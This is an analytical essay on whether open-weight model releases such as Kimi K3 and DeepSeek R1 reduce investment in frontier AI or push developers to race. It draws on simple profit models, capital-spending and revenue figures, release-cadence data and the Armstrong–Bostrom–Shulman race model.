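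OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would gain if governments or customers turned against open ones. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) reports that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, compared Ball to a taco company executive trying to ban advances in taco technology. But the argument is awkward for OpenAI, because it implies that the company's investors may not get their money back. OpenAI's official position was milder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", and the company later signed the industry's letter in favour of open weights.

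Ball expects that if open models came to dominate, governments would end up paying for AI as a public service, an outcome he calls "full AI communism". He says that when he worked in government, a surprising number of self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data center costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models there and give them away. He finds this prospect dystopian, but the frontier could advance just as fast if a government spent as much on training as investors would have.

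### Profit as the reward for innovation

Economists have long argued that free copying can weaken the incentive to find new ideas. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, traces the argument to Joseph Schumpeter in 1942 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. A new idea is expensive to find and almost free to copy. Once it is found, people benefit most if everyone can use it for the cost of copying. But then the firm that found it can't charge for it, and a firm that expects this may never look. A temporary monopoly makes the idea more expensive for a while, but the prospect of that profit gives firms a reason to fund the search. Similarly, an AI model is very expensive to train, but its weights cost almost nothing to copy.

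Bostrom wrote in 2017 that AI progress would plausibly be faster if a single developer chose to share more than its commercial interest required. He could not say whether progress would be faster or slower if a law or custom pushed all developers towards openness.

A rule requiring all developers to give away their discoveries would lower what each expects to earn from new research, so all of them may cut it. When only one developer gives its ideas away, its rivals can use them and still keep their own discoveries secret, so they have as much reason to invest as before.

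Bostrom weighed some gains against that loss. Researchers at different companies would duplicate less of each other's work, and nobody would have to negotiate over patents. Companies would also still have some commercial reasons to do research. Copying takes time, so the firm that has an idea first keeps a head start. Firms also do original research partly to maintain the skills they need to understand other people's. And a firm may own something that its idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a way to reach ore it already owns.

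Bostrom's analysis supports publishing a method such as Attention Residuals more clearly than it supports publishing K3's weights. His favourable conclusion applies when a developer chooses to publish and no rule obliges others to follow, as with Moonshot's release of K3. But he limited it to theory and better methods, as opposed to "a particular product that directly competes with commercial alternatives", and K3 is such a product. He also mentioned an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, a philanthropist's free inventions displace so much commercial research that growth falls. And he assumed that the money an open developer gives up would not otherwise have funded research, which may not be true of Moonshot.

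### When a training run still pays

A small calculation shows how a free model could stop a training run. Suppose that a developer spends y million dollars on training a model and then sells access to it for ten months. A month's use of the model is worth 2√y million dollars to its customers, so the developer has to spend four times as much to make the model worth twice as much. Customers can also use a free model on which someone else spent x million dollars. They will pay only for the difference:

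revenue = 10 × (2√y − 2√x)

profit = revenue − y

The developer profits most by spending until the last million dollars brings in exactly one million in revenue, which happens when y is 100. The free model doesn't change this figure, because it lowers revenue by 20√x however much the developer spends. But it does reduce the profit at that level of spending, to 100 − 20√x.

If an equally good free model arrives after five months instead of ten, the developer has half as long to earn money from its own model. The 10 in the formula becomes 5, and the best level of spending falls from 100 to 25.

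| Spent on the best free model at launch ($ millions) | Profit from spending 100 and selling for ten months | Profit from spending 25 and selling for five months |
|---|---|---|
| no free model | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 60 | 5 |
| 16 | 20 | −15 |
| 25 | 0 | −25 (no sales) |
| 36 | −20 | −25 (no sales) |

If the developer has ten months to sell its model, a better free model doesn't change the size of the training run until x passes 25, when the developer abandons the run. With five months, the developer trains a much smaller model even if there is no free competitor at launch, and abandons the run once x passes 6.25. Ball's argument therefore depends at least as much on how soon free models catch up as on how good they are when a closed model comes out. Epoch AI estimated that catching up takes about four months on average.

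The table describes a developer with nothing to sell yet. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models, so they compare training a new model with continuing to sell the current one. Suppose there is no free model, and over ten months a developer can earn $80 million from its current model or $200 million from a new one that costs $100 million to train. Training the new model leaves it $20 million better off. If someone then publishes a free model exactly as good as the current one, the current model earns nothing and the new one earns $120 million. After the $100 million training cost, the developer is still $20 million better off training the new model.

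The free model has cut the developer's income by $80 million without weakening its reason to train a successor. The developer may find it harder to pay for the training run, because it has to persuade investors to lend money it could previously have taken from its own earnings. But its incentive to train the successor shrinks only when a free model is better than the one it already sells.

Published methods have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer in the example could use a method like Attention Residuals, which by Moonshot's figure makes compute go 1.25 times as far. It would maximize its profit by spending $125 million, and that profit would be 125 − 20√x million dollars. The run would then be profitable until x reached about 39, rather than 25. Against a free model with x at 36, the developer would make $5 million with the published method and lose $20 million without it. An open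 developer that publishes both its weights and its methods could therefore leave a leading competitor slightly better or worse off, depending on how good the model and the methods are.

The calculation also assumes that the size of the market is fixed. If twice as many customers want the model but the time to sell it halves, the changes cancel out and the best level of spending is 100 again. The calculation also assumes a single closed developer, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other. That competition would keep prices down even if nobody published any weights, so a free model would reduce profits by less. Developers may also want a better model for their own research, or work faster in response to a free competitor, and governments may pay for one for military reasons. A training run that investors refused to fund would still not go ahead, but together these factors make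 it hard to infer from falling prices that investment will fall.

### Whether free models take the revenue

Free weights save a company the cost of developing a model, but the company still has to pay for the chips and electricity that every answer uses, as the analyst Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, and OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 reportedly needs many more tokens to do the same work. If Sol finishes a task in 100,000 tokens and K3 takes 200,000, the customer pays $3 for the output either way. Ball also doubted that K3 was cheap to run, which is in tension with his fear that such models will deter investment in their competitors.

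Thompson's other reason for calm is that chips are scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have enough computers to meet demand for the best models, so both can charge high prices, and publishing weights doesn't create any chips. Scientific American reported that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of capacity. The asset manager Vontobel agrees in *Open vs. closed models* (2026) that chip scarcity, while it lasts, determines what people pay to use a model. But it warns that if supply catches up, the same free models could set off a price war.

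Thompson gives an example of how such a market works. Three suppliers can each make ten units of the same product, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Buyers want 25 units at $20, so the price settles at $20. The lowest-cost supplier earns a profit of $100, the next earns $50, and the third earns nothing. Thompson thinks the frontier developers are the lowest-cost suppliers, because they have spent months optimising models at a given level of ability before anyone else reaches it.

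His example can also illustrate Ball's worry. Suppose that free weights let a cloud company with spare chips enter the market and make ten units at a cost of $12 each. Three suppliers can now produce a total of 30 units at a cost of $15 or less per unit. If buyers want no more than 30 units at $15, the price falls to $15, and the cheapest supplier's profit halves from $100 to $50. That supplier is still the most profitable firm in the market, but it has half as much to spend on research.

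*Kimi* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing, cites estimates that closed developers keep more than 80% of what they charge for API access after paying to run the model, while companies that host open models keep about 40 to 45%. A developer that keeps $80 of every $100 spends $20 running the model. If competition cut its margin to 45%, it would charge about $36 for the same work and keep about $16. It would have to sell almost five times as much to have the same amount left for training.

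Sales might grow that much. Vontobel cites data from Ramp, a payments company, showing that its business customers' token use rose about tenfold in a year and a half. Their total spending more than quadrupled, even though prices fell sharply. Thompson also expects revenue from running models to grow much faster than the cost of training them. But Ramp's customers are mostly mid-sized American firms, and a few heavy users account for much of the growth.

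So far, free models have taken a larger share of use than of money. Vontobel reports that on OpenRouter, open-weight models account for most of the tokens but only a small minority of the spending. Mozilla found that in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, where Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices. Vontobel cites research by MIT Sloan and Georgia Tech estimating that closed models still handle about 80% of all tokens worldwide, though that research is older than K3. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, although many were testing them.

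In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, half used open and closed models together, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. This overlap limits how much revenue any one open release can take from closed models at once, but developers who use both could easily move more of their work to free models if closed ones became too expensive.

Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that free models can limit what everyone else charges even without a large market share, because buyers can always threaten to switch. If he is right, the closed developers' 80% share gives their investors little assurance that prices will hold.

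Closed competitors have the same effect, however. In June 2025 Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights it did not publish, at a quarter of the price of OpenAI's o3. The two models performed about equally well, and OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. The Chinese technology writer 心怡 (2026) describes these events in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* ("The greater the capital spending, the shorter the lead") and adds that first place on a popular ranking of chatbots changed hands 21 times in 39 months. Without any open-weight models, OpenAI would still face competition from Google and Anthropic.

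The best example of Ball's mechanism comes from China. In May 2024 DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, cut its API price to about a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Within about two weeks ByteDance had advertised prices 99.3% below the industry's, Alibaba had cut its own by 97%, and Baidu had made its main models free. The large companies could afford this because cheap models brought customers to their cloud businesses, but start-ups would have had to charge less than it cost them to run their models. In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, one of the best-known start-ups, gave up pretraining very large models, and the team doing that work joined Alibaba's cloud division.

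A price war thus ended one company's attempts to build large models, although closed developers cut prices as aggressively as open ones. But Chinese developers as a group did not slow down noticeably. DeepSeek released R1 the same month, and K3 came a year and a half later. Prices also recovered. 心怡 writes that Z.ai raised its API prices by 67 to 100% when it released GLM-5 in February 2026, and that K3 costs the same per token as Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet. Mozilla reports that in August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their former level. Developers that publish their weights evidently need to earn money too, so they can't keep prices near zero indefinitely.

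### Who else would pay

Kristian Stout argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a reply to Ball on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, that even if selling access to models became a poor business, somebody else might pay to build frontier models. His example is Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does and became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry. Investors kept funding computing by putting their money into the things people built on Linux. Stout also argues, against Ball, that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they value them, and that if they don't, the extra ability isn't worth the price to them.

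That last point supports customers' choices more than it answers Ball's claim about pace. Customers may be sensible to decide that last year's model is good enough, but the frontier would still move more slowly as a result.

Linux is also a mixed precedent. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, peteridah recalls that Sun Microsystems, which sold computers with its own version of the Unix operating system, lost its customers to cheap machines running Linux. Oracle bought Sun in 2009 for about $7.4 billion. Google, Amazon and Facebook made the largest fortunes because they no longer had to pay for an operating system. OpenAI and Anthropic could end up like Sun while the rest of the industry does very well.

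Operating systems kept improving after Sun declined because thousands of people and companies could each improve a small part of Linux. A frontier training run, by contrast, requires someone to commit billions of dollars in advance, which a thousand small contributors can't easily do bit by bit. *Open-source communism*, a blog post replying to Ball, points out that Google, Microsoft and Meta all pay for programming languages that they give away. This comparison has the same problem, because a programming language costs far less to develop than a frontier model does.

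A better reason to expect continued investment is that some companies gain when models are cheap. Like Bostrom's mining company, Nvidia and the cloud companies own something that better models make more valuable. A Letter a Day describes this as a company funding free products in one layer of an industry to protect its profits in another. Its example is Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight models, which is more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

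Meta makes its money from advertising. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Patience places at the frontier, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta earns nothing directly from either. A developer like Meta can lose all its income from selling access and still have a reason to train the next model.

But the companies that gain from cheap models don't necessarily need better ones. Nvidia would gladly sell chips to run K3 in every office in the world. It would support frontier training only if better models led people to buy more chips. So far they have, because new abilities such as long programming tasks use many tokens. If demand grew just as fast with existing models, Nvidia would have less reason to pay for new ones.

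Ball's argument applies best to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the strongest public models, because they depend on selling access to models and on investors who expect them to keep doing so. It applies much less to Google and Meta, which can pay for training with profits from their other businesses.

Some people think Chinese developers are releasing free models to ruin American developers. This would be *dumping*, which means selling below cost to destroy competitors, usually so that the seller can raise prices once they have gone. Stout thinks open release nearly rules this out, because a developer that has published its weights can't stop others from offering the same model cheaply. He is right about models already published, but the developer could still keep its next model closed once its competitors had gone. Alibaba kept its best models closed for a time in 2026, though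 not because any competitor had gone.

### Spending since R1 and K3

Investors have been afraid of cheap open models before. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors mainly feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply, a slightly different argument from Ball's. American technology shares had recovered by August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025).

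Spending rose after that. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from about $114 billion a year earlier. The four companies had spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, the last year before R1. The table gives their plans for all of 2026.

| Company | Plan in January ($ billions) | Plan in July ($ billions) | Plan in October ($ billions) |
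|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

K3 came out in July, and by October total planned spending had barely changed. Microsoft was the only company to cut its plan, because suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses in October.

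These figures count against the prediction that free models would soon make investors pull back. They are weaker evidence about Ball's long-term claim. Companies order chips and buildings well ahead, so three months is too short to see K3's effect, and spending could have grown even faster without R1 and K3. Capital spending, the measure Ball chose, also doesn't distinguish between training new models and running old ones. Vontobel cites a Deloitte forecast that running models would take up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. Free models need data centres too, so capital spending could rise even if Ball is right and they reduce the part of it that goes into frontier training.

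Closed developers' revenue is a more direct test. Patience reported that Anthropic told prospective investors it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 45% more than in the second quarter, even though K3's weights were available for two of the three months. Growth slowed sharply from about 147% the quarter before, but no company of that size could keep up that rate for long. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11%.

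OpenAI has done worse. Its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Xinhua cites media reports that customers responded weakly to GPT-6.2. Some of them may have moved to free models, but they could also have gone to Anthropic or Google, and the published figures don't show which.

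OpenAI's revenue was one of several reported reasons for the fall in AI shares that autumn. Patience links the first drops, in mid-October, to bad inflation figures that made another interest rate rise more likely. Shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company with heavy debts, fell by 15.5% in a day. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 index of large companies fell by 4.4%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to voters' support for limits on data centres, and *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (CNA, 2026) mentioned that governments might halt construction.

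AI shares fell again on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's record-breaking stock market listing. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) also mentions a critical report on the chipmaker AMD by an investor betting against its shares. On 4 December Nvidia lost almost 8% after news that it would probably miss a deadline for filing its accounts. Nvidia's chief executive had appeared before senators the day before over chips suspected of reaching China illegally.

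These explanations concern interest rates, building permits and individual companies, so the fall shouldn't count as evidence for Ball's argument without something more specific linking it to free models. Reporters' explanations for share prices are partly guesswork, though, and investors who worried about returns on AI spending may also have had free models in mind.

Higher interest rates could nevertheless make his argument more important. Yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% in October. In the earlier example, suppose the developer has to borrow the cost of its training run and repay 15% more than it borrowed. The best level of spending falls from $100 million to about $76 million, and the developer abandons the run once x passes about 19 instead of 25. A free model with x at 20 would then stop a run that would have been profitable before rates rose.

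### From less money to a later model

If free models do reduce investment, the length of the delay to the next frontier model depends on the size of the cut. Suppose developers' effective compute would otherwise grow fourfold every year. With a fifth less of it, they would reach any given level about 1.9 months late, which would cancel out the most time that Attention Residuals could save them. If investment halved, the delay would be six months.

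Those delays stay the same from year to year because developers lose a fixed share of their compute. A lower rate of growth would matter more, because the delay would lengthen over time. If effective compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, developers would take about six months longer to reach a level that would otherwise take two years, and more than a year longer to reach one that would otherwise take four.

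Google would limit the slowdown if OpenAI and Anthropic cut back. It could continue with money from its other businesses, and its models are already close behind theirs. The frontier would then advance at Google's pace.

Open developers would also find it harder to compete. If they rely on distilling closed models, as the White House says Moonshot did, a slower frontier gives them less to learn from. The best free model would improve more slowly, closed developers would keep their lead for longer, and training a new model would become profitable again. Ball himself doubts that distillation explains K3's performance. If he is right, the slowdown would hold open developers back less, and free models could keep improving while closed developers cut back. But then somebody would be paying for Moonshot's increasingly expensive training runs, and progress at the frontier would depend on how long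 they were willing to pay.

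## Whether open release makes developers hurry

A developer that has the money and methods for a better model still has to decide when to train it and when to release it. A competitor's open release could make it start training sooner, shorten its safety tests, or skip a pause it would otherwise have taken. Only earlier training directly changes the pace of building, while shorter tests mostly change when the public gets a model that already exists.

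### How sharing shrinks a lead

Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, but a more important one on how close the race is. By openness he mainly meant publishing code and ideas promptly. He thought it could cost the leading developer the chance to pause:

1. Developers differ in their methods, their data and their computing power.
2. If everyone publishes their methods, only the differences in data and computing power remain.
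3. More developers are then close to the best one, so the leader's margin is smaller.
4. Some safety work may depend on details of the finished system, so nobody can do it in advance. Suppose it takes six months once the AI is working.
5. If the leader is less than six months ahead, doing this work hands the lead to someone else, who may be less careful.

He added that a larger group of close competitors is more likely to include at least one that will go ahead without safeguards, and has a harder time agreeing to wait.

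Suppose a developer is nine months ahead, with six of those months coming from better methods and three from more computing power. It can pause for six months and still be ahead. If everyone learns its methods, its lead shrinks to three months, and the same pause leaves it three months behind. Published weights can also shrink a lead, because competitors can start from the finished model even if they don't know how to make one.

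Today's leaders are overtaken quickly. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, but between February 2024 and the summer of 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. Open-weight models were behind for nearly all of that time, so closed developers were mostly overtaking each other. Even without open developers, a closed developer couldn't pause for six months and expect to stay ahead.

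Open developers matter more if the leading closed developers agree to pause together. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the leaders in 2026, so an open developer that kept improving at its usual rate would catch up four months into a six-month pause. An open developer that relied on distilling the leaders' models would slow down when the leaders did. But Moonshot would be just as close behind if it kept its weights private. Publishing them lets other developers start from K3, and those developers would also have to join the agreement.

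### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In its model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

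A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who builds safe AI, and if e is 1, it considers a competitor's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

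ε × s × e / μ = ε / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1, including cases where they know more.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
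| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in this model. So does more information about teams' capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a competitor just behind it has to cut safety to stay in front. But extra teams make a disaster less likely if teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win. With μ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

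Open release can raise n by bringing more developers close to the frontier, and lower μ by narrowing the differences between them. With five teams and no information, halving μ raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Open release probably adds little information, because competitors can already test a closed model through its API.

But open release might also lower enmity, e, since losing to a developer that publishes its model is less bad than losing to one that keeps it. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes a similar argument about theft. If a rival state can steal the winner's weights, winning is less valuable and losing is less harmful, so states have less reason to race. In the formula for s, only the product of e and n matters, so doubling the number of teams while halving the enmity would leave the danger unchanged.

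In the model, one team always wins, but nothing determines whether this happens in 2027 or 2035. Teams can't copy each other, spend more or release anything along the way, and they choose their level of safety only once. The model therefore describes how competition leads teams to cut corners, and it is relevant to pace only where precautions take time. It also leaves out agreements between teams. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build, so the safest amount of information in their model may not be the safest in practice. *Racing to Ruin* is a newer paper on trust and transparency in AI races, and Clark (2026) sees many parallels in it with nuclear arms control (*Import AI 468*).

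### What it costs to wait

In a June 2026 complaint about delayed releases, quoted by Willison, Ball assumed that a new model has only a few months to earn back much of its cost. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how short that period is, using weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace. The median frontier model lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and three-quarters within 20. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

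On average, the share fell by about 7% a week. If a finished model loses ground at the same rate while it waits for release, a developer that holds it back for 26 weeks will launch with e^(−0.07 × 26), or about 16%, of the share it could have had. Ball was right that developers lose a lot by waiting, although the loss may be smaller among large companies that have built systems around one model, since they can't switch as easily as OpenRouter's customers.

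However, the newer models come from closed competitors as well as open ones, and it is less clear that a free model makes waiting more expensive. A free model as good as the developer's current one takes as much income from the current model as it would from the successor, so a month's delay costs the same as before. If the free model is better than the current one, it takes more from the successor than from the current model, so a delay costs less.

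*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* uses a more general version of this reasoning to conclude that better open models either reduce the incentive to train a better closed one or leave it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result for competitors of any kind. In their model of the market, with prices held fixed, a stronger competitor lowers the extra profit a developer can expect from improving its own model, unless the developer already has about two-thirds of the market.

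These calculations leave out several reasons to hurry. Customers who leave for a free model may never return, so a month's delay could cost more than that month's sales. A developer short of cash may need income from its next model right away. Some developers also care about their rank. A company that wants to offer the best open-weight model has to respond when someone publishes a better one, even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. A government may care more about being ahead of other countries than about revenue.

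Some evidence suggests that people who adapt open models hurry. *Racing to Release (2026)* reports that later adaptations on Hugging Face tended to get fewer "likes" than earlier ones of similar promise. This gives developers a reason to publish quickly, but they are fine-tuning existing models, so their haste affects adoption much more than the development of frontier models.

A developer can also be wrong to hurry. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that moving fast in AI is not clearly good even for a selfish company, however much everyone involved calls it a race. This doesn't make developers less likely to hurry, since their pace depends on what they believe.

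### After DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and by the weekend its app was the top free app in Apple's App Store. On Monday 27 January, Sam Altman posted that R1 was impressive and welcomed the competition, adding, "we will pull up some releases", meaning OpenAI would bring them forward. His post, reproduced in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*, is the most direct statement by the head of a frontier company that an open-weight model made his company hurry.

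The release dates give little support to the claim that OpenAI brought releases forward. BGR guessed at the time that Altman was referring to o3. When OpenAI unveiled that model in December, it said it would release the smaller o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. It released o3-mini on 31 January, as planned. The full o3 came out on 16 April, according to Epoch AI, later than OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI may have brought forward something else, such as its deep research tool, released on 2 February, but Altman's post did not name any product.

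Altman also had a reason to sound energetic that day, because investors were selling AI shares. In the same series of posts, he argued that computing power was "more important now than ever before", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Axios also mentioned alarm at Meta. Meta released Llama 4 that April, but SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) lists no major releases from Meta in the year to June 2026, so alarm evidently doesn't always lead to new models.

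### After Kimi K3

Moonshot offered K3 through its own service eleven days before it published the weights, which allows a rough test of whether the weights themselves cause the reaction. On the first day, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, and noted that outsiders could not yet inspect or run the model themselves. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) described the same anxiety on 20 July, a week before the weights came out. People were reacting to K3's test results, price and Chinese origin, but they knew the weights were coming, so the promise of openness may also have contributed.

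It is hard to find a release that came earlier because of K3. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Meta launched models in the same eight-day period, but K3 came at the end of it, too late to have caused those launches. Google was also under pressure. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports admiring comments about K3 from Google DeepMind researchers, but also that Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro had been delayed for months because it was missing its performance targets, especially in programming. Pressure from a competitor can lead a company to release a finished model sooner, but an unfinished model still has to be improved first.

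K3 may have had more influence on rules that would make developers wait. Five weeks before its release, Anthropic had proposed letting the US government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that David Sacks responded to K3 by warning that America would lose the race if it got "bogged down" in such controls, and that company heads were already arguing that they couldn't slow down because China would catch up. If this argument defeats a rule that would have made every American developer wait, K3 will have affected their timing even if no company changed its own plans. But Sacks could have made much the same argument about an equally good Chinese model with private weights.

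### Google and ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a developer hurrying followed a closed release. OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 and never published the weights. Google had shown a similar conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had kept it from the general public, partly because a chatbot that made things up could damage its reputation. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper reported that Google planned to show more than 20 AI products that year, speed up its reviews of whether new technology was fair and ethical, and reconsider how much risk it would accept.

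Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard got a fact wrong about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, and in December it released Gemini, the combined group's first large model.

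Google clearly released a chatbot sooner than it had intended, and became less cautious to do so. ChatGPT's effect on how quickly Google built new models is less certain. Google would have trained a successor to its existing models anyway, but ChatGPT gave it a reason to concentrate its people and computers on building one. No comparable record exists for R1 or K3.

ChatGPT, R1 and K3 each had visible success that threatened a competitor's business or standing. Open-weight models without such success have caused little alarm. For example, no leading company is known to have changed its plans because of BLOOM. Closed models also still make competitors hurry. The investor Tunguz wrote that Claude Fable, a closed model, had "an entire industry redoubling to catch up".

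Openness may still add to a model's success. Other companies can host an open model, which makes it cheaper and easier to get, and outsiders can check the developer's claims. R1 might have caused less alarm if it had been a closed Chinese service that few Western companies trusted. Openness would then make developers hurry more by helping a good model spread, and the size of this effect would depend on how well the model would have done if closed.

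### Whether releases became more frequent

If competition is making developers hurry, they should be releasing models more often. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) measured the gaps between 67 major releases by seven developers from March 2023 to July 2026.

| Period | OpenAI, average gap (days) | Anthropic, average gap (days) | All seven developers together (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103 | 116 | 29 |
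| 2025 | 52 | 55 | 14 |
| First half of 2026 | 35 | 29 | 8 |

The last column exaggerates the change, because the combined gap shrinks whenever another developer starts releasing models. The gaps for OpenAI and Anthropic don't have this problem, and they fell by two-thirds or more. But Segreto attributes part of the fall to companies no longer saving their improvements for one big annual release.

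SwiftAlerts excluded minor updates and still found that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up, but Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not doing so consistently. All five faced the same open competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic depend most on selling access to their models, so they had the most reason to react to free ones. They also use their own programming tools to build their next models, which could have made them faster without outside pressure. SwiftAlerts adds that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

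Faster progress can itself shorten the gaps. Zhang and colleagues reason that a company waits until an improvement is large enough to justify the cost of testing and launching a new model, so that

time between releases = smallest improvement worth releasing / rate of progress

If progress doubles in speed, the gap halves even if no developer feels hurried. Progress did speed up. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But the faster trend began in September 2024 with OpenAI's closed o1 models, four months before DeepSeek's open R1.

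More frequent releases also affect the public more than the engineers. If a developer finishes improvements at a steady rate, each one waits on average half the time between releases. OpenAI went from 103 days between releases to 35, which cut that wait from about 52 days to 18. The public therefore gets each improvement about five weeks sooner, but this is a one-off gain, and the company is not necessarily building faster.

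### Weights that nobody can recall

Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw those copies, restrict them to certain customers or add safeguards to them, as it could with a closed model. In July 2025 Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying OpenAI's gpt-oss models to run more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." This can make a careful developer take longer over an open release than over a closed one.

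Open release also limits what a later pause could achieve. Even if every frontier developer agreed to stop training and shut down its existing services, everyone else would still have the best published model. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 at 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A pause could keep the newest abilities out of general use, but not those of a model a few months older.

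Published models would also keep improving through post-training, some of which AI systems can now do. Clark reports that Locus, software from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model, and beat the human baseline when given a very large amount of compute.

Zhang and colleagues point out that weights don't wear out, and that a model loses its value only because competitors release stronger ones. This ordinarily happens soon after a model is published. During a pause, few stronger models would appear, so the last model published before the pause would remain important for much longer.

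Even after weights are published, a ban on large new training runs could slow the frontier, because developers would still need chips to train more powerful models. But the ban might not hold for as long as it would if no weights had been published. Suppose the largest training run anyone can hide uses one-sixteenth of the compute that the best model needed when the ban began, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third every year. A hidden developer starting from nothing would match that model after log 16 / log 3, or about 2.5 years. If published weights saved it three-quarters of the compute, it would need only log 4 / log 3, or about 1.3 years.

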